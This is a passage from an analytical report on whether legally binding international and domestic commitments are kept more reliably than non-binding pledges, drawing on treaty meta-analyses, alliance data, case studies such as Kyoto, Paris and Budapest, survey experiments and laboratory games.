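Monitoring is the hardest of these factors to handle, because making a commitment legally binding may itself lead to more monitoring. Researchers should hold monitoring constant if they want to isolate the effect of legal form, but not if they want to compare the treaties and pledges that governments actually make, since better monitoring may be one of the reasons a treaty works.

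Whether screening is a problem also depends on the decision being made. A bank deciding whether to lend to a country that has accepted Article VIII can treat acceptance as a good sign even if the treaty only screens, at least until conditions change. A legislator deciding whether to turn an industry's pledge into a statute cannot rely on screening, because the statute will also cover firms that never volunteered.

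## Have legally binding international agreements been kept more often?

No study of international agreements meets all the conditions of a fair test. Researchers have compared states inside a treaty with states outside it, one kind of binding agreement with another, and allies that went to war as promised with allies that didn't. They have not compared a large group of treaties with similar non-binding pledges. The closest comparison comes from a handful of cases in which a state made both a binding and a non-binding promise on the same subject.

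### Do treaties achieve what they are meant to?

The broadest review of treaties is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which combined the results of earlier quantitative research. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with a team member, only about 82 of these reported results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

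Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) suggests that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the states that join may be those least willing to comply, which would make the treaties look less effective than they are.

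The team also compared four features of treaties: information sharing, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement (sanctions such as fines or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement and policy field among the planned analyses.

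But the evidence for enforcement is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on two environmental treaties, which may differ from the rest in many other ways. That is weak support for Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that future treaties without enforcement in these fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

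Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. Reciprocity is a plausible reason, because a government that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs. Its absence may also explain why oversight did so little in other areas. A government that mistreats its citizens has little reason to fear better monitoring if getting caught loses it no cooperation and little standing.

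The timing of the effects also counts against legal obligation as the cause. Studies found larger effects when they measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes the effects as much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. A state that still has to ratify is not yet bound by the treaty's main obligations, so the change in behaviour mostly came too early for those obligations to have caused it. Poirier and Hoffman credit the negotiations, which bring officials together and attract attention. States may also sign when they are already changing their policies, as many were before they accepted the IMF's Article VIII.

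The review has two limits as a test of the ranking. To combine studies with very different outcomes, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A small effect in a very large sample can have a high z-statistic, so the review is better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how large it was. The review also includes no pledges, so it can't show whether treaties work better than pledges do. A human rights treaty that changed nothing might still have done no worse than a declaration with the same text.

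### Do American treaties outlast executive agreements?

The United States can make a binding international agreement in two ways. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement rests on ordinary legislation, which Congress has often passed in advance, or occasionally on the president's own constitutional powers. Both are equally binding under international law, so comparing them tests the effect of domestic procedure while holding legal force constant.

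Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements in the State Department's annual list of treaties in force between 1982 and 2012. Only 5 per cent had gone through the Senate as treaties. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list, and estimated the yearly risk of this, controlling for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. A typical agreement had about a 14 per cent chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty, and about a 40 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement.

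Nyarko's explanation is that winning over the Senate takes effort, which a president will make only for a promise he takes seriously. If so, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be larger when the president has less support there. It was slightly larger. Nyarko's estimates imply that a treaty's risk of ending was 73 per cent lower than an executive agreement's when support was weak, and 69 per cent lower when it was strong. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because every president in the period needed votes from the other party to reach two-thirds.

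Koremenos (2019) points out in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that an agreement can end without having failed, since many are meant to be temporary. The United States made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with farm surpluses, and changed the goods and quantities each time. Coffee producers and importers signed an agreement in 1962 and renegotiated its quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. A permanent agreement would have frozen those shares, which the African producers whose output was growing would not have wanted.

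Koremenos also examined 76 agreements that the United States had joined, drawn from her own random sample. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices, and to have an end date. Nyarko did not control for intended duration, so at least part of the gap he found may reflect how long the parties wanted the agreements to last. The same problem affects START I, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. He counts it as having ended, although it ran its full term to December 2009 and a new treaty replaced it.

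A permanent treaty may also last because it requires little. Koremenos thinks the coffee agreements required a larger change in US policy than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. Nyarko's study is therefore good evidence that Senate-approved treaties stay in force longer, but weak evidence that governments are more likely to keep them. Gartzke and Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* raises a similar doubt about military alliances. Those of democracies last longer, but this doesn't show that democracies fight when an alliance requires it.

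### How often do allies fight when they have promised to?

Wars test alliances more directly, because an ally either fights or doesn't. Alliances are usually legally binding, so again there is no group of political pledges to compare them with, but the record does show how often states keep binding promises when doing so is dangerous.

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances vary widely. Two studies from the 1980s put the figure at 27 and 23 per cent, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023). In 2000, Leeds, Long and Mitchell put it at 74.5 per cent for 1816 to 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found 50 per cent overall and 41 per cent for defence pacts. With updated data, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* puts the share at about two-thirds over two hundred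 years.

The first jump, from about a quarter to three-quarters, came mainly from reading the treaties. The early studies measured whether a state joined its ally's war. Leeds and her colleagues checked whether the treaty covered that kind of war and whether the state did what it had promised, which might have been only to stay neutral. For example, the treaty behind the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization obliged the United States to defend Pakistan only against communist aggression, so the United States did not break it by not defending Pakistan in the 1971 war with India. Storm notes, however, that the United States also had a separate agreement with Pakistan.

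The later fall comes mostly from the years after 1945, when alliances seem to have been much less reliable. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* attributes the low figure for multilateral alliances in this period to a small number of closely related cases. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States honoured no alliance commitments after 1945, yet most of its alliances survived. Storm thinks the definition is partly to blame, since an ally counts as reliable only if it enters the war. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys but did not join the fighting.

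A more basic problem is that researchers can observe whether allies keep their promise only when the alliance has failed to prevent a war. Suppose 100 alliances each face a possible attacker, and 80 of them would be honoured. Attackers can partly tell which ones, so they attack 10 per cent of the reliable alliances and 80 per cent of the unreliable ones. There are then 24 wars, and allies keep their promise in 8 of them. The measured rate is 33 per cent, although 80 per cent of the alliances would be honoured.

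Selection can also work in the other direction. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) argues that alliances are costly to form, so the states that form them tend to be those likely to honour them. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Even on the more favourable recent estimates, states broke between a quarter and a third of the alliances tested by war, so legal form was far from a guarantee of compliance.

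### Canada's two climate promises

Canada made a binding and a non-binding promise to cut its emissions, and broke both. The binding Kyoto Protocol, which it ratified in 2002, required its average emissions in 2008–12 to be 6 per cent below the 1990 level. In 2010 its emissions were about 17 per cent above that level.

Under the Kyoto Protocol's penalty, a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But countries had yet to negotiate their targets for the next period, and any of them could leave on a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could rule on its compliance. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of permits abroad. The legal penalty (F) was therefore close to zero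 for any government willing to leave.

In 2010 Canada pledged under the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement, to cut its emissions to 17 per cent below the 2005 level by 2020. Emissions fell by about 9 per cent, even though the pandemic had closed much of the economy. Canada published its emissions every year, so a lack of monitoring does not explain why it missed either this target or its earlier, legally binding one under the Kyoto Protocol. The growth of its oil industry made both targets unattractive to meet, and neither carried a penalty large enough to outweigh this. The comparison is close but imperfect, because the Copenhagen target was easier and a different government had made the Kyoto commitment.

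All 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period met their targets, counting permit trading. But this count leaves out the two countries most likely to fail, Canada, which had withdrawn, and the United States, which never ratified. Many ex-communist members had also met their targets before they signed, because their heavy industry collapsed after 1990. This explains why Kyoto is one of the weaker treaties in the review by Hoffman and colleagues despite its perfect compliance record.

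### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a binding treaty, but its emission targets are not binding. It requires each member to "prepare, communicate and maintain" a national pledge, but not to achieve it. According to *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2025), countries report on their progress and meet every five years to take stock, and those that fall short risk only their reputations. On the last day of negotiations, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

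If legal form were decisive, members should keep the procedural duty to submit pledges and neglect the targets. At first most did submit them, and by 2021 pledges had come from 181 of 195 signatories, according to Melnick and Smith. But this duty is easy to meet, because a government may promise as little as it likes. Most governments then missed the February 2025 deadline for the next round and were not penalised, though many submitted later that year. The depth of the commitments and governments' own interests explain this record at least as well as legal form does.

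Making the targets non-binding brought in more countries. Kyoto set targets only for developed and ex-communist states, whereas almost every state submitted a target under Paris. The effect on emissions is harder to judge, because a pledge can serve an electoral purpose. In Melnick and Smith's model, a party that opposes climate policy may announce an ambitious target it doesn't mean to meet. Its greener rival would try to meet the target, which would put off voters who dislike the expense. Battaglini and Harstad found a similar incentive to sign weak treaties, so governments can exploit a promise this way whether or not it is binding.

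### Russia's promises to Ukraine

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders and not use force against it. In return, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The memorandum's legal status is disputed. The United States has treated it as political, while Ukraine registered it with the UN as a treaty in 2014.

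Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 broke legally binding promises as well as the Budapest Memorandum, whose failure critics often blame on its weak form. In a friendship treaty signed in 1997 and ratified by both parliaments, Russia and Ukraine had promised to respect each other's territory and borders. Nobody disputes that this treaty was binding, and it was still in force in 2014. The annexation also violated the UN Charter, a binding treaty that forbids taking territory by force.

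The breach was obvious to everyone, so better monitoring would not have helped. Neither document provided for enforcement. The memorandum obliged the other signatories only to consult, and to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. A binding promise by the United States to defend Ukraine might have deterred Russia, but that would have been a different promise, which the Americans had deliberately avoided making by offering "assurances" instead of "guarantees".

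This case can show only that legal form was not enough. Russia's leaders wanted Crimea badly, and in Guzman's model states break very burdensome promises whatever their form. People also remember the memorandum because Russia broke it, while border promises that states keep, whether legal or political, attract little attention.

### How the United States leaves its agreements

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment, but it came with unusually intrusive inspections. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was staying within its main limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Iran's conduct fits the repeated game well, because it mostly kept its promise while inspectors were watching and its partners were cooperating, and stopped after the United States defected.

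The Iran nuclear deal also shows that the enforcement of a promise can be separate from its legal form. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution that let any remaining party restore UN sanctions if Iran seriously failed to comply. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, over the objections of Russia and China.

The Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". They were right, but presidents have left treaties too, so the United States might have withdrawn even if the deal had been one.

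| Commitment | Form | American exit |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Treaty approved by the Senate | 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | 2018 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Treaty approved by the Senate | 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Treaty approved by the Senate | 2020 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Binding agreement, joined without a Senate vote | 2020, and again in January 2026 after rejoining in 2021 |
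| UN climate convention (1992) | Treaty approved by the Senate | Ordered by the president in January 2026, with a year's notice required |

The two nuclear treaties with Moscow lasted about thirty years each, and the Iran deal less than three. That fits Nyarko's finding, but the agreements differed in more than their legal form. Moscow could respond to an American withdrawal by building missiles of its own. The treaties also had support from both American parties, whereas the Iran deal had none from Republican senators and would not have passed as a treaty. That lack of support explains why the deal was not made a treaty and much of why it ended so soon.

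Leaving a treaty is usually lawful, so an exit is usually not a breach. All the binding agreements in the table let members withdraw after giving notice, and the resulting delay can matter. The Paris Agreement did not allow any member to give notice in the first three years, so when President Trump decided in 2017 to leave, the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. His successor rejoined within months. By contrast, the American exit from the Iran deal took effect at once. The Paris delay did less to preserve American policy than American membership, however, because the administration had said in 2017 that it would stop working towards its Paris target.

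The Senate's role in approving treaties gives it little control over withdrawal from them. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites the view of Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith that a president may withdraw from a treaty alone if Congress is silent, but that his authority would be much less certain if Congress had forbidden withdrawal. In December 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law. Congress had also required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the administration gave notice of withdrawal in 2020 without waiting.

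A foreign government that relies on an American treaty can therefore infer that 67 senators once supported it, which is useful evidence of screening. But the next president might be able to withdraw without any senator's agreement.

### Why banking regulators follow a non-binding standard

The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital is the best-known example of a successful non-binding agreement. A committee of regulators from about a dozen rich countries wrote it, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, most of which had no seat on the committee and no duty to follow it.

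The Basel banking standard was not legally binding between states, but there were other reasons to follow it. A bank that ignored the standard could find it harder to borrow, and foreign regulators could refuse to let it open branches. Governments also wrote the standard into their own law, which made it binding on the banks. Basel therefore shows that governments may not need a treaty to pass similar laws if they each expect to gain from them, but it doesn't show that pledges can replace law.

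Adoption has been less complete where the standard was inconvenient. The committee now publishes reviews of its members, and in 2014 its reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant". The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the January 2023 deadline for applying the last part of the third accord. Selection also matters here, because countries whose banks wanted foreign business had the most to gain from adopting the standard. Some others may have adopted it mainly on paper.

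In Simmons's account, investors and trading partners enforce the IMF's binding Article VIII. Much the same people watch whether a country's banks meet the non-binding Basel standard. In finance, outsiders with money at stake seem to have done much of the enforcing, whether or not the promise was legally binding.

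## Do people punish the breach of a binding promise more?

Comparing real treaties with real pledges cannot isolate the effect of legal form, because they differ in too many other ways. A survey experiment can remove most of those differences. Everyone reads about the same government making the same decision, but the description of the promise varies at random. If legal form adds to the loss of standing (L), people should judge the government more harshly for breaking a binding promise than a non-binding one.

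The most direct test is Wallace's (2013) *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, which reports experiments in two national surveys in the United States. People were less willing to support torture when they learned of a legal commitment against it. Wallace also varied obligation, precision and delegation, the three properties that Abbott and colleagues separate. People's attitudes depended little on how binding the rules were, and much more on how precise they were and how far states had handed enforcement to a third party.

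If this holds beyond torture, a government that breaks a precise pledge with an outside judge could lose as much support as one that breaks a vague treaty. But torture is an unusual subject, since many people have firm moral views on it whatever the law says. The evidence that law affects opinion on torture is also mixed. In a later experiment, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that telling Americans about violations of torture law did not change their support for torture.

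### Do people object to the broken law or the broken word?

People may object to a broken agreement simply because they dislike the policy that breaks it. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, tried to separate this dislike from disapproval of the breach itself. About 3,500 Americans recruited online read that cheap European metal brackets threatened jobs at an American manufacturer, and that the president had restricted imports. Some also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the WTO. The president's approval was 58.0 per cent among those who read this additional information and 68.8 per cent among those who did not.

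Most of the drop came from people who had no opinion on free trade, whose approval fell by 14 points. Approval fell by about 5 points among supporters of free trade and 6 among opponents, and either of those falls could be due to chance. Chaudoin concludes that people with firm views on a policy care little whether it breaks a promise. The main experiment supports this only weakly, because his figures imply that the difference between a 14-point fall and a 5-point fall could also be due to chance. A follow-up supports him better. The treaty argument lowered approval by only 2.4 points among people who first answered questions linking trade to lost jobs, compared with about 10 points among everyone else.

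Another result suggests that some of the effect has nothing to do with agreements. One group read only that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences". Among people without an opinion on trade, this argument lowered approval by 7.6 points, and Chaudoin could not statistically distinguish its effect from that of the treaty argument.

Chaudoin then asked about 500 people a version of the question that bears directly on the ranking. Three groups read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements, each with a different reason to care:

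- The United States would be going back on its word.
- Europe would retaliate against American products.
- The WTO's court would rule that the restrictions broke international law.

Each version lowered approval by 10 to 12 points compared with a group that read no such argument. Going back on one's word lowered approval about as much as breaking the law. However, even the first version mentioned an agreement, so it did not describe a purely political promise. With roughly 125 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a sizeable difference between the versions.

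Law seems to influence people more than custom does. Japanese survey respondents became more willing to end commercial whaling when they read that it violated an international convention and that Japan's constitution requires the government to observe treaties. Reading only that few other rich countries hunt whales had no clear effect. Reading about the convention without the constitution had no clear effect either, so people may respond to a treaty mainly when they see it as part of their own country's law.

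### How voters respond to climate pledges

Experiments on climate pledges show that a promise can influence voters even when breaking it carries no penalty. In late 2018, Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults to imagine that the United States had either stayed out of the Paris Agreement or joined it and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent within ten years. Respondents then chose between policies. The share who preferred a 25 per cent cut, costing the average household $32 a month, to doing nothing was 64 per cent without the pledge and 78 per cent with it. Among Republicans, support rose from 46 to 66 per cent.

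A pledge had even more influence when the alternative was a smaller, cheaper cut. The share of people who chose the 25 per cent cut over a 10 per cent cut costing $10 a month was 36 per cent without a pledge and 65 per cent with one.

Another experiment with 1,248 people changed the size of the pledge. The table combines its results with those of the first experiment and gives the percentage of people who preferred the larger cut in each pair.

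| Choice | No pledge | 10% pledge | 25% pledge | 30% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut or no action | 64 | 76 | 78 | 69 |
| 25% cut or 10% cut | 36 | 28 | 65 | 57 |
| 10% cut or no action | 74 | 84 | 75 | 71 |

The pledge shifted opinion most when one option would keep it and the other would break it. A pledge of 30 per cent raised support for the 25 per cent cut less than a pledge of exactly 25 per cent did, because both options fell short of 30 per cent. A pledge of 10 per cent made people less willing to support a larger cut. This fits Wallace's finding that precision matters, and also shows that a precise promise can do harm if it is too modest.

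The results also bear on whether concern for their standing leads governments to keep promises that become burdensome. In Guzman's model, other states stop blaming a government for breaking a promise once the burden of keeping it is high enough. Tingley and Tomz tested how voters react in a second experiment, which varied the monthly cost of the 25 per cent cut from $16 to $128. Fewer voters supported the cut as it became more expensive, but the pledge still added 14 or 15 percentage points to the share who preferred the cut to doing nothing. Wallace likewise found that law had its largest effect where the pressure to use torture was greatest.

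Tingley and Tomz also told a random subset of respondents that the agreement was voluntary. This made no difference to their answers. People may have assumed that the agreement was voluntary anyway, expected a broken pledge to have serious consequences even without formal penalties, or simply thought it wrong to break a promise.

### How much of the anger is about the promise?

These experiments measured support for keeping a pledge, whereas *Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker, 2024) examined how people judge a leader who breaks one. In April 2022, the researchers asked 1,232 American adults about a future president who had inherited a pledge to cut emissions by 65 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged about 0.73 if the president's policies would meet the target and 0.28 if they would prevent the country from meeting it.

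The gap of 0.45 is very large, but probably overstates the whole country's reaction. Almost half the sample were Democrats and only 15 per cent were Republicans, whose approval fell much less. If Democrats, Republicans and independents had been weighted equally, the gap would have been about 0.38.

A president who misses a climate target also has a weaker climate policy, which many respondents would dislike even without a promise. Casler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in April 2024, with about 2,000 people. Everyone read that the president had increased support for electric vehicles and renewable energy. Half also read that independent monitors said these policies made the country much more likely to meet its pledge. Approval was 0.55 without this information and 0.58 with it.

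The effect, 0.037 before rounding, is about a twelfth of the earlier gap. This suggests that much of the apparent anger over the broken pledge was about climate policy. But the second experiment probably understates the effect of a breach, since it compared good news about the pledge with no news, and nobody in it read that the president had broken the pledge. The true effect of breaking a climate pledge, separate from the policy, probably lies between the two estimates.

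Voters also took some account of whether other countries kept their pledges. In the 2022 experiment, approval of a president who broke the pledge was 0.25 if other big emitters, such as China and Europe, were keeping theirs, and 0.31 if they were not. A leader therefore loses slightly less by breaking a pledge when others break theirs too, as one would expect with a conditional commitment. But approval of a president who kept the pledge hardly depended on what other countries did, so most respondents did not treat the promise as strictly conditional.

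None of the climate experiments included a legally binding target. They show that people can punish their own government for breaking a political commitment, but not whether people would punish it more for breaking a legal one.

### What happens when the government answers back

A government accused of breaking a promise can apologise, blame someone else or attack its accuser. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, tested how well these responses work. In May 2020, 2,529 Americans read about a future US government that had violated a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons, according to the treaty's expert body. In the torture case, the government had handed a person over to a country that then tortured him. One group read nothing about the government's response, while others read one of several defences.

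Every type of defence increased the share of people who said they would vote for the government, though each worked in a different way:

- When the government apologised or renewed its commitment to the treaty, the share who thought it likely to violate international law again fell from over 60 per cent to 45 per cent.
- When it announced that it had fired a low-level official who had ignored its policy, people rated it somewhat better on honesty, competence, lawfulness and loyalty to its citizens.
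- When it appealed to the national interest or denied the expert body's authority, people were more inclined to think that it looked after its citizens, but also expected it to break the law again.

These defences reduced the damage but did not remove it. The government received the most support when the experts later concluded that it had complied, although being cleared of an accusation may win more support than never facing one.

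The government could therefore recover some of its support among voters even after experts had officially found it in breach. A legal penalty is harder to explain away, if someone can collect it. Morse and Pratt tested only treaties, so their results don't show whether a broken pledge is easier to explain away than a broken treaty. It might be, because a pledge often leaves more room for interpretation, but a vague treaty does too.

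The best defence also depends on the government's supporters. Apologies appealed more to people who were wary of using military force than to those who favoured it. A leader with hawkish supporters may therefore prefer to attack the treaty, and may even draw attention to the breach.

### What survey answers leave out

In all these surveys, researchers told people about the promise and usually whether a policy would keep or break it. This is equivalent to setting the detection probability (q) in the promise game at 1, so the results estimate how much standing a government loses after everyone has noticed the breach. Outside a survey, as Morse and Pratt point out, someone must first reveal the breach, and citizens must then blame the government for it, think less of it and act on that opinion. Many people would not do all of this. In Chaudoin's main experiment, a third of those who had read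 the treaty argument could not pick it out of a list of four at the end of a survey of about ten minutes.

Suppose a broken promise lowers approval by 10 points among voters who heard and remembered it, but only one voter in five did. Overall approval would then fall by 2 points, which a government might easily accept in return for a popular policy. Legal form could matter even if voters don't care about it, because a lawsuit or a tribunal's ruling may bring the breach to more people's attention. A survey that tells everyone about the breach doesn't measure this effect.

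Lower approval may also lose a leader few votes. In late 2022, Casler and colleagues asked 2,013 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed at random in twelve respects, including party, age and tax policy. Candidates who planned to miss the country's climate pledge lost about 6 percentage points of support overall and 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly preferred them. Party loyalty also limited the loss. When a Democrat faced a Republican, Democratic respondents chose their own party's candidate 67 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent when that candidate rejected the pledge.

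A leader whose supporters never wanted the promise therefore risks little at an election by breaking it. The risk is greater in a party that supports the promise. In hypothetical Democratic primaries, candidates who rejected the climate pledge lost 14 points.

Most respondents in these studies were American, and people elsewhere may react differently. In experiments in Israel and Turkey, telling people that their country was breaking international law sometimes made them more supportive of their government or its policy. Surveys of voters leave out foreign investors and trading partners, who matter most in Simmons's account of Article VIII. They also don't show how customers or staff would respond to a company that broke its word.

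### Do policymakers fear breaking an unenforced promise?

What negotiators expect from a breach also matters, because voters don't negotiate agreements. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 95 members of the American policy elite with an average of 22 years' relevant experience, including former members of Congress and senior trade and Treasury officials. Each considered a possible trade agreement. The survey separately varied the risk that the United States would later fail to comply and whether the agreement had a formal enforcement mechanism.

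The respondents were significantly less willing to join when there was a 50 per cent chance that their own country would default. If fear of the legal penalty (F) explained this, an enforcement mechanism should have made them more reluctant, but it didn't. More patient respondents were especially wary of promises the country might break, as the repeated game would predict. Hafner-Burton and colleagues tentatively suggest that these respondents gave more weight to the long-term consequences.

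The result also suggests that a promise can screen out unwilling parties even when there is no penalty for breaking it. If officials avoid commitments they expect to break, other countries can learn something about an agreement's members from the fact that they joined. This fits poorly with Battaglini and Harstad's model, in which governments seeking re-election sign treaties that their successors may break.

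But the experiment compared enforced agreements with unenforced ones, rather than treaties with pledges. It also relied on what 95 people said they would do. Officials may be more careful to avoid false promises in a survey than in office. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol without a politically workable plan for making the cuts it required.

### Promises in the laboratory

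In laboratory games, people make promises to each other and win or lose real money by breaking them. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports one of the best-known of these experiments. Player A could end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B got $10 whatever the result, and A got $12 unless the die came up 1, which left A with nothing.

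B therefore gained $4 by not rolling. The players were anonymous and met only once, and an A who got nothing couldn't be sure whether B had chosen not to roll or had rolled a 1. B faced no fine and had no reputation or future cooperation to lose. A purely self-interested B would never roll, but 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll when the players could not communicate, and 67 per cent did when B could first send A a message. The share of As who trusted B also rose, from 56 to 74 per cent.

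Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that people feel guilty about disappointing someone who is counting on them. Christoph Vanberg proposed a different explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) and tested it by switching some players' partners after they had exchanged messages. Some players who had made a promise now faced a stranger who had received a similar promise from somebody else. The stranger's expectations were just as high, but these players chose the generous option only about half the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time when they kept their original partner. Players seemed to care much more about keeping their own word than about keeping someone else's.

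Some people, then, are averse to breaking a promise even when nobody would find out. In the promise game, this aversion would be an addition to c that remains even when q is zero. It could make a pledge credible where the formula q(F + L) predicts failure. But Vanberg's result also suggests that a new president or chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge may feel little need to keep it, because they didn't make the promise themselves. A law still applies after the leadership changes, unless somebody repeals it.

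Penalties become more important when several people share a resource that each is tempted to overuse. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had players draw on a common resource. In some versions players could talk, pay to fine one another, or do both. Discussion alone increased cooperation considerably. Fines without discussion achieved little, because punishing each other used up much of what players gained. Groups that could discuss a plan and chose to back it with fines did best, obtaining about 90 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 56 per cent for groups that could adopt fines but chose not to.

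Groups that voted for fines, like states that join treaties, may have been more cooperative to begin with. But fines without discussion failed, so a penalty alone isn't enough. The players also needed a shared idea of what counted as a breach, as the customers do in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

Reviewing pledges may be a poor substitute for penalties. In 2016, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a "pledge and review" process like the one in the Paris Agreement, using a game in which players contributed money to prevent a shared loss. Players who knew that others would review their conduct promised more, but the review had little effect on how much they contributed. Reviewers could criticise them but not penalise them. The survey results may therefore give less reason for optimism than they seem to, because people who disapprove of a broken promise may have no way to penalise the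 promiser.

*CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in similar games and compares four ways to support cooperation: repeating the game, letting players see each other's reputation, letting them delegate their choices to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that make payments depend on what happens. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models, while repetition worked much less well when a model's partners varied. This matches the theory, in which a penalty matters most when the same players can't expect to meet again. However, the results concern how models play games, and the contracts in these games are enforced automatically, unlike a WTO ruling.

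## What happens when governments and industries choose pledges over law at home?

The advantage of a legal promise over a pledge should be greatest within a country, where courts and inspectors can enforce the law. This applies more to companies than to governments, because governments control most of the people who would enforce a law against them.

### Do legal limits on borrowing work?

A fiscal rule is a numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Governments are tempted to break such rules because voters enjoy the spending now and a later government has to repay the debt. Some countries put the rule in the constitution, some in an ordinary statute, and some leave it to an agreement between parties:

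- Germany's constitution limits federal borrowing. In November 2023 the constitutional court struck down a plan to move €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. To loosen the limit in March 2025, its supporters needed two-thirds of both houses of parliament.
- A US statute of 1985 set falling deficit targets, backed by automatic spending cuts. Congress postponed the targets in 1987 and replaced them in 1990, both times by ordinary legislation.
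- In Sweden the level of the budget target rests on agreement between the parties in parliament. Public debt has fallen from about 70 per cent of GDP in the mid-1990s to about a third.

As expected, the German rule was harder to change than the American one. But the Swedish target also lasted, probably because a severe crisis in the early 1990s had made all the large parties wary of debt.

Larger comparisons have the same problem, since countries that dislike debt are more likely to adopt a rule. *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined the results of 30 studies. Taken at face value, the studies show that rules restrain governments. But those that ignored why countries adopt rules gave biased results, and studies that found an effect seemed more likely to be published. Once Heinemann and colleagues allowed for both problems, the effect was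 no longer statistically significant. Rules may still work, but this evidence is too imprecise to show it.

The meta-analysis treats fiscal rules as a group, so its main result doesn't show whether constitutional rules are stronger than others. Two IMF economists, Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud, later used the spread of rules between neighbouring countries to separate the effect of the rules from that of a government's own preferences. The average effect disappeared, but well-designed rules still improved budgets. In Europe, too, rules seem to reduce debt more where formal enforcement procedures and independent fiscal councils back them.

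The best evidence on legal rank comes from Henning Bohn and Robert Inman's comparison of 47 American states from 1970 to 1991. Rules requiring the budget to balance at the end of the year raised surpluses, while rules requiring only a balanced plan at the start had little effect. The effective rules were in constitutions rather than statutes, and worked best where voters, rather than politicians, chose the state's supreme court. This supports the idea that law binds a government more tightly when it is hard to repeal and an independent court applies it. However, Bohn and Inman compared legal rules only with each other, not with equally strict political agreements.

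Binding rules are less effective when the enforcers sympathise with the offender. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact sets binding limits on deficits and debt, but the member states' finance ministers have a say in whether to punish one another. In 2003 they put proceedings against France and Germany on hold, and in 2016 they accepted fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. The EU fined no country for an excessive deficit in the pact's first 25 years.

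### How often do parties keep their election promises?

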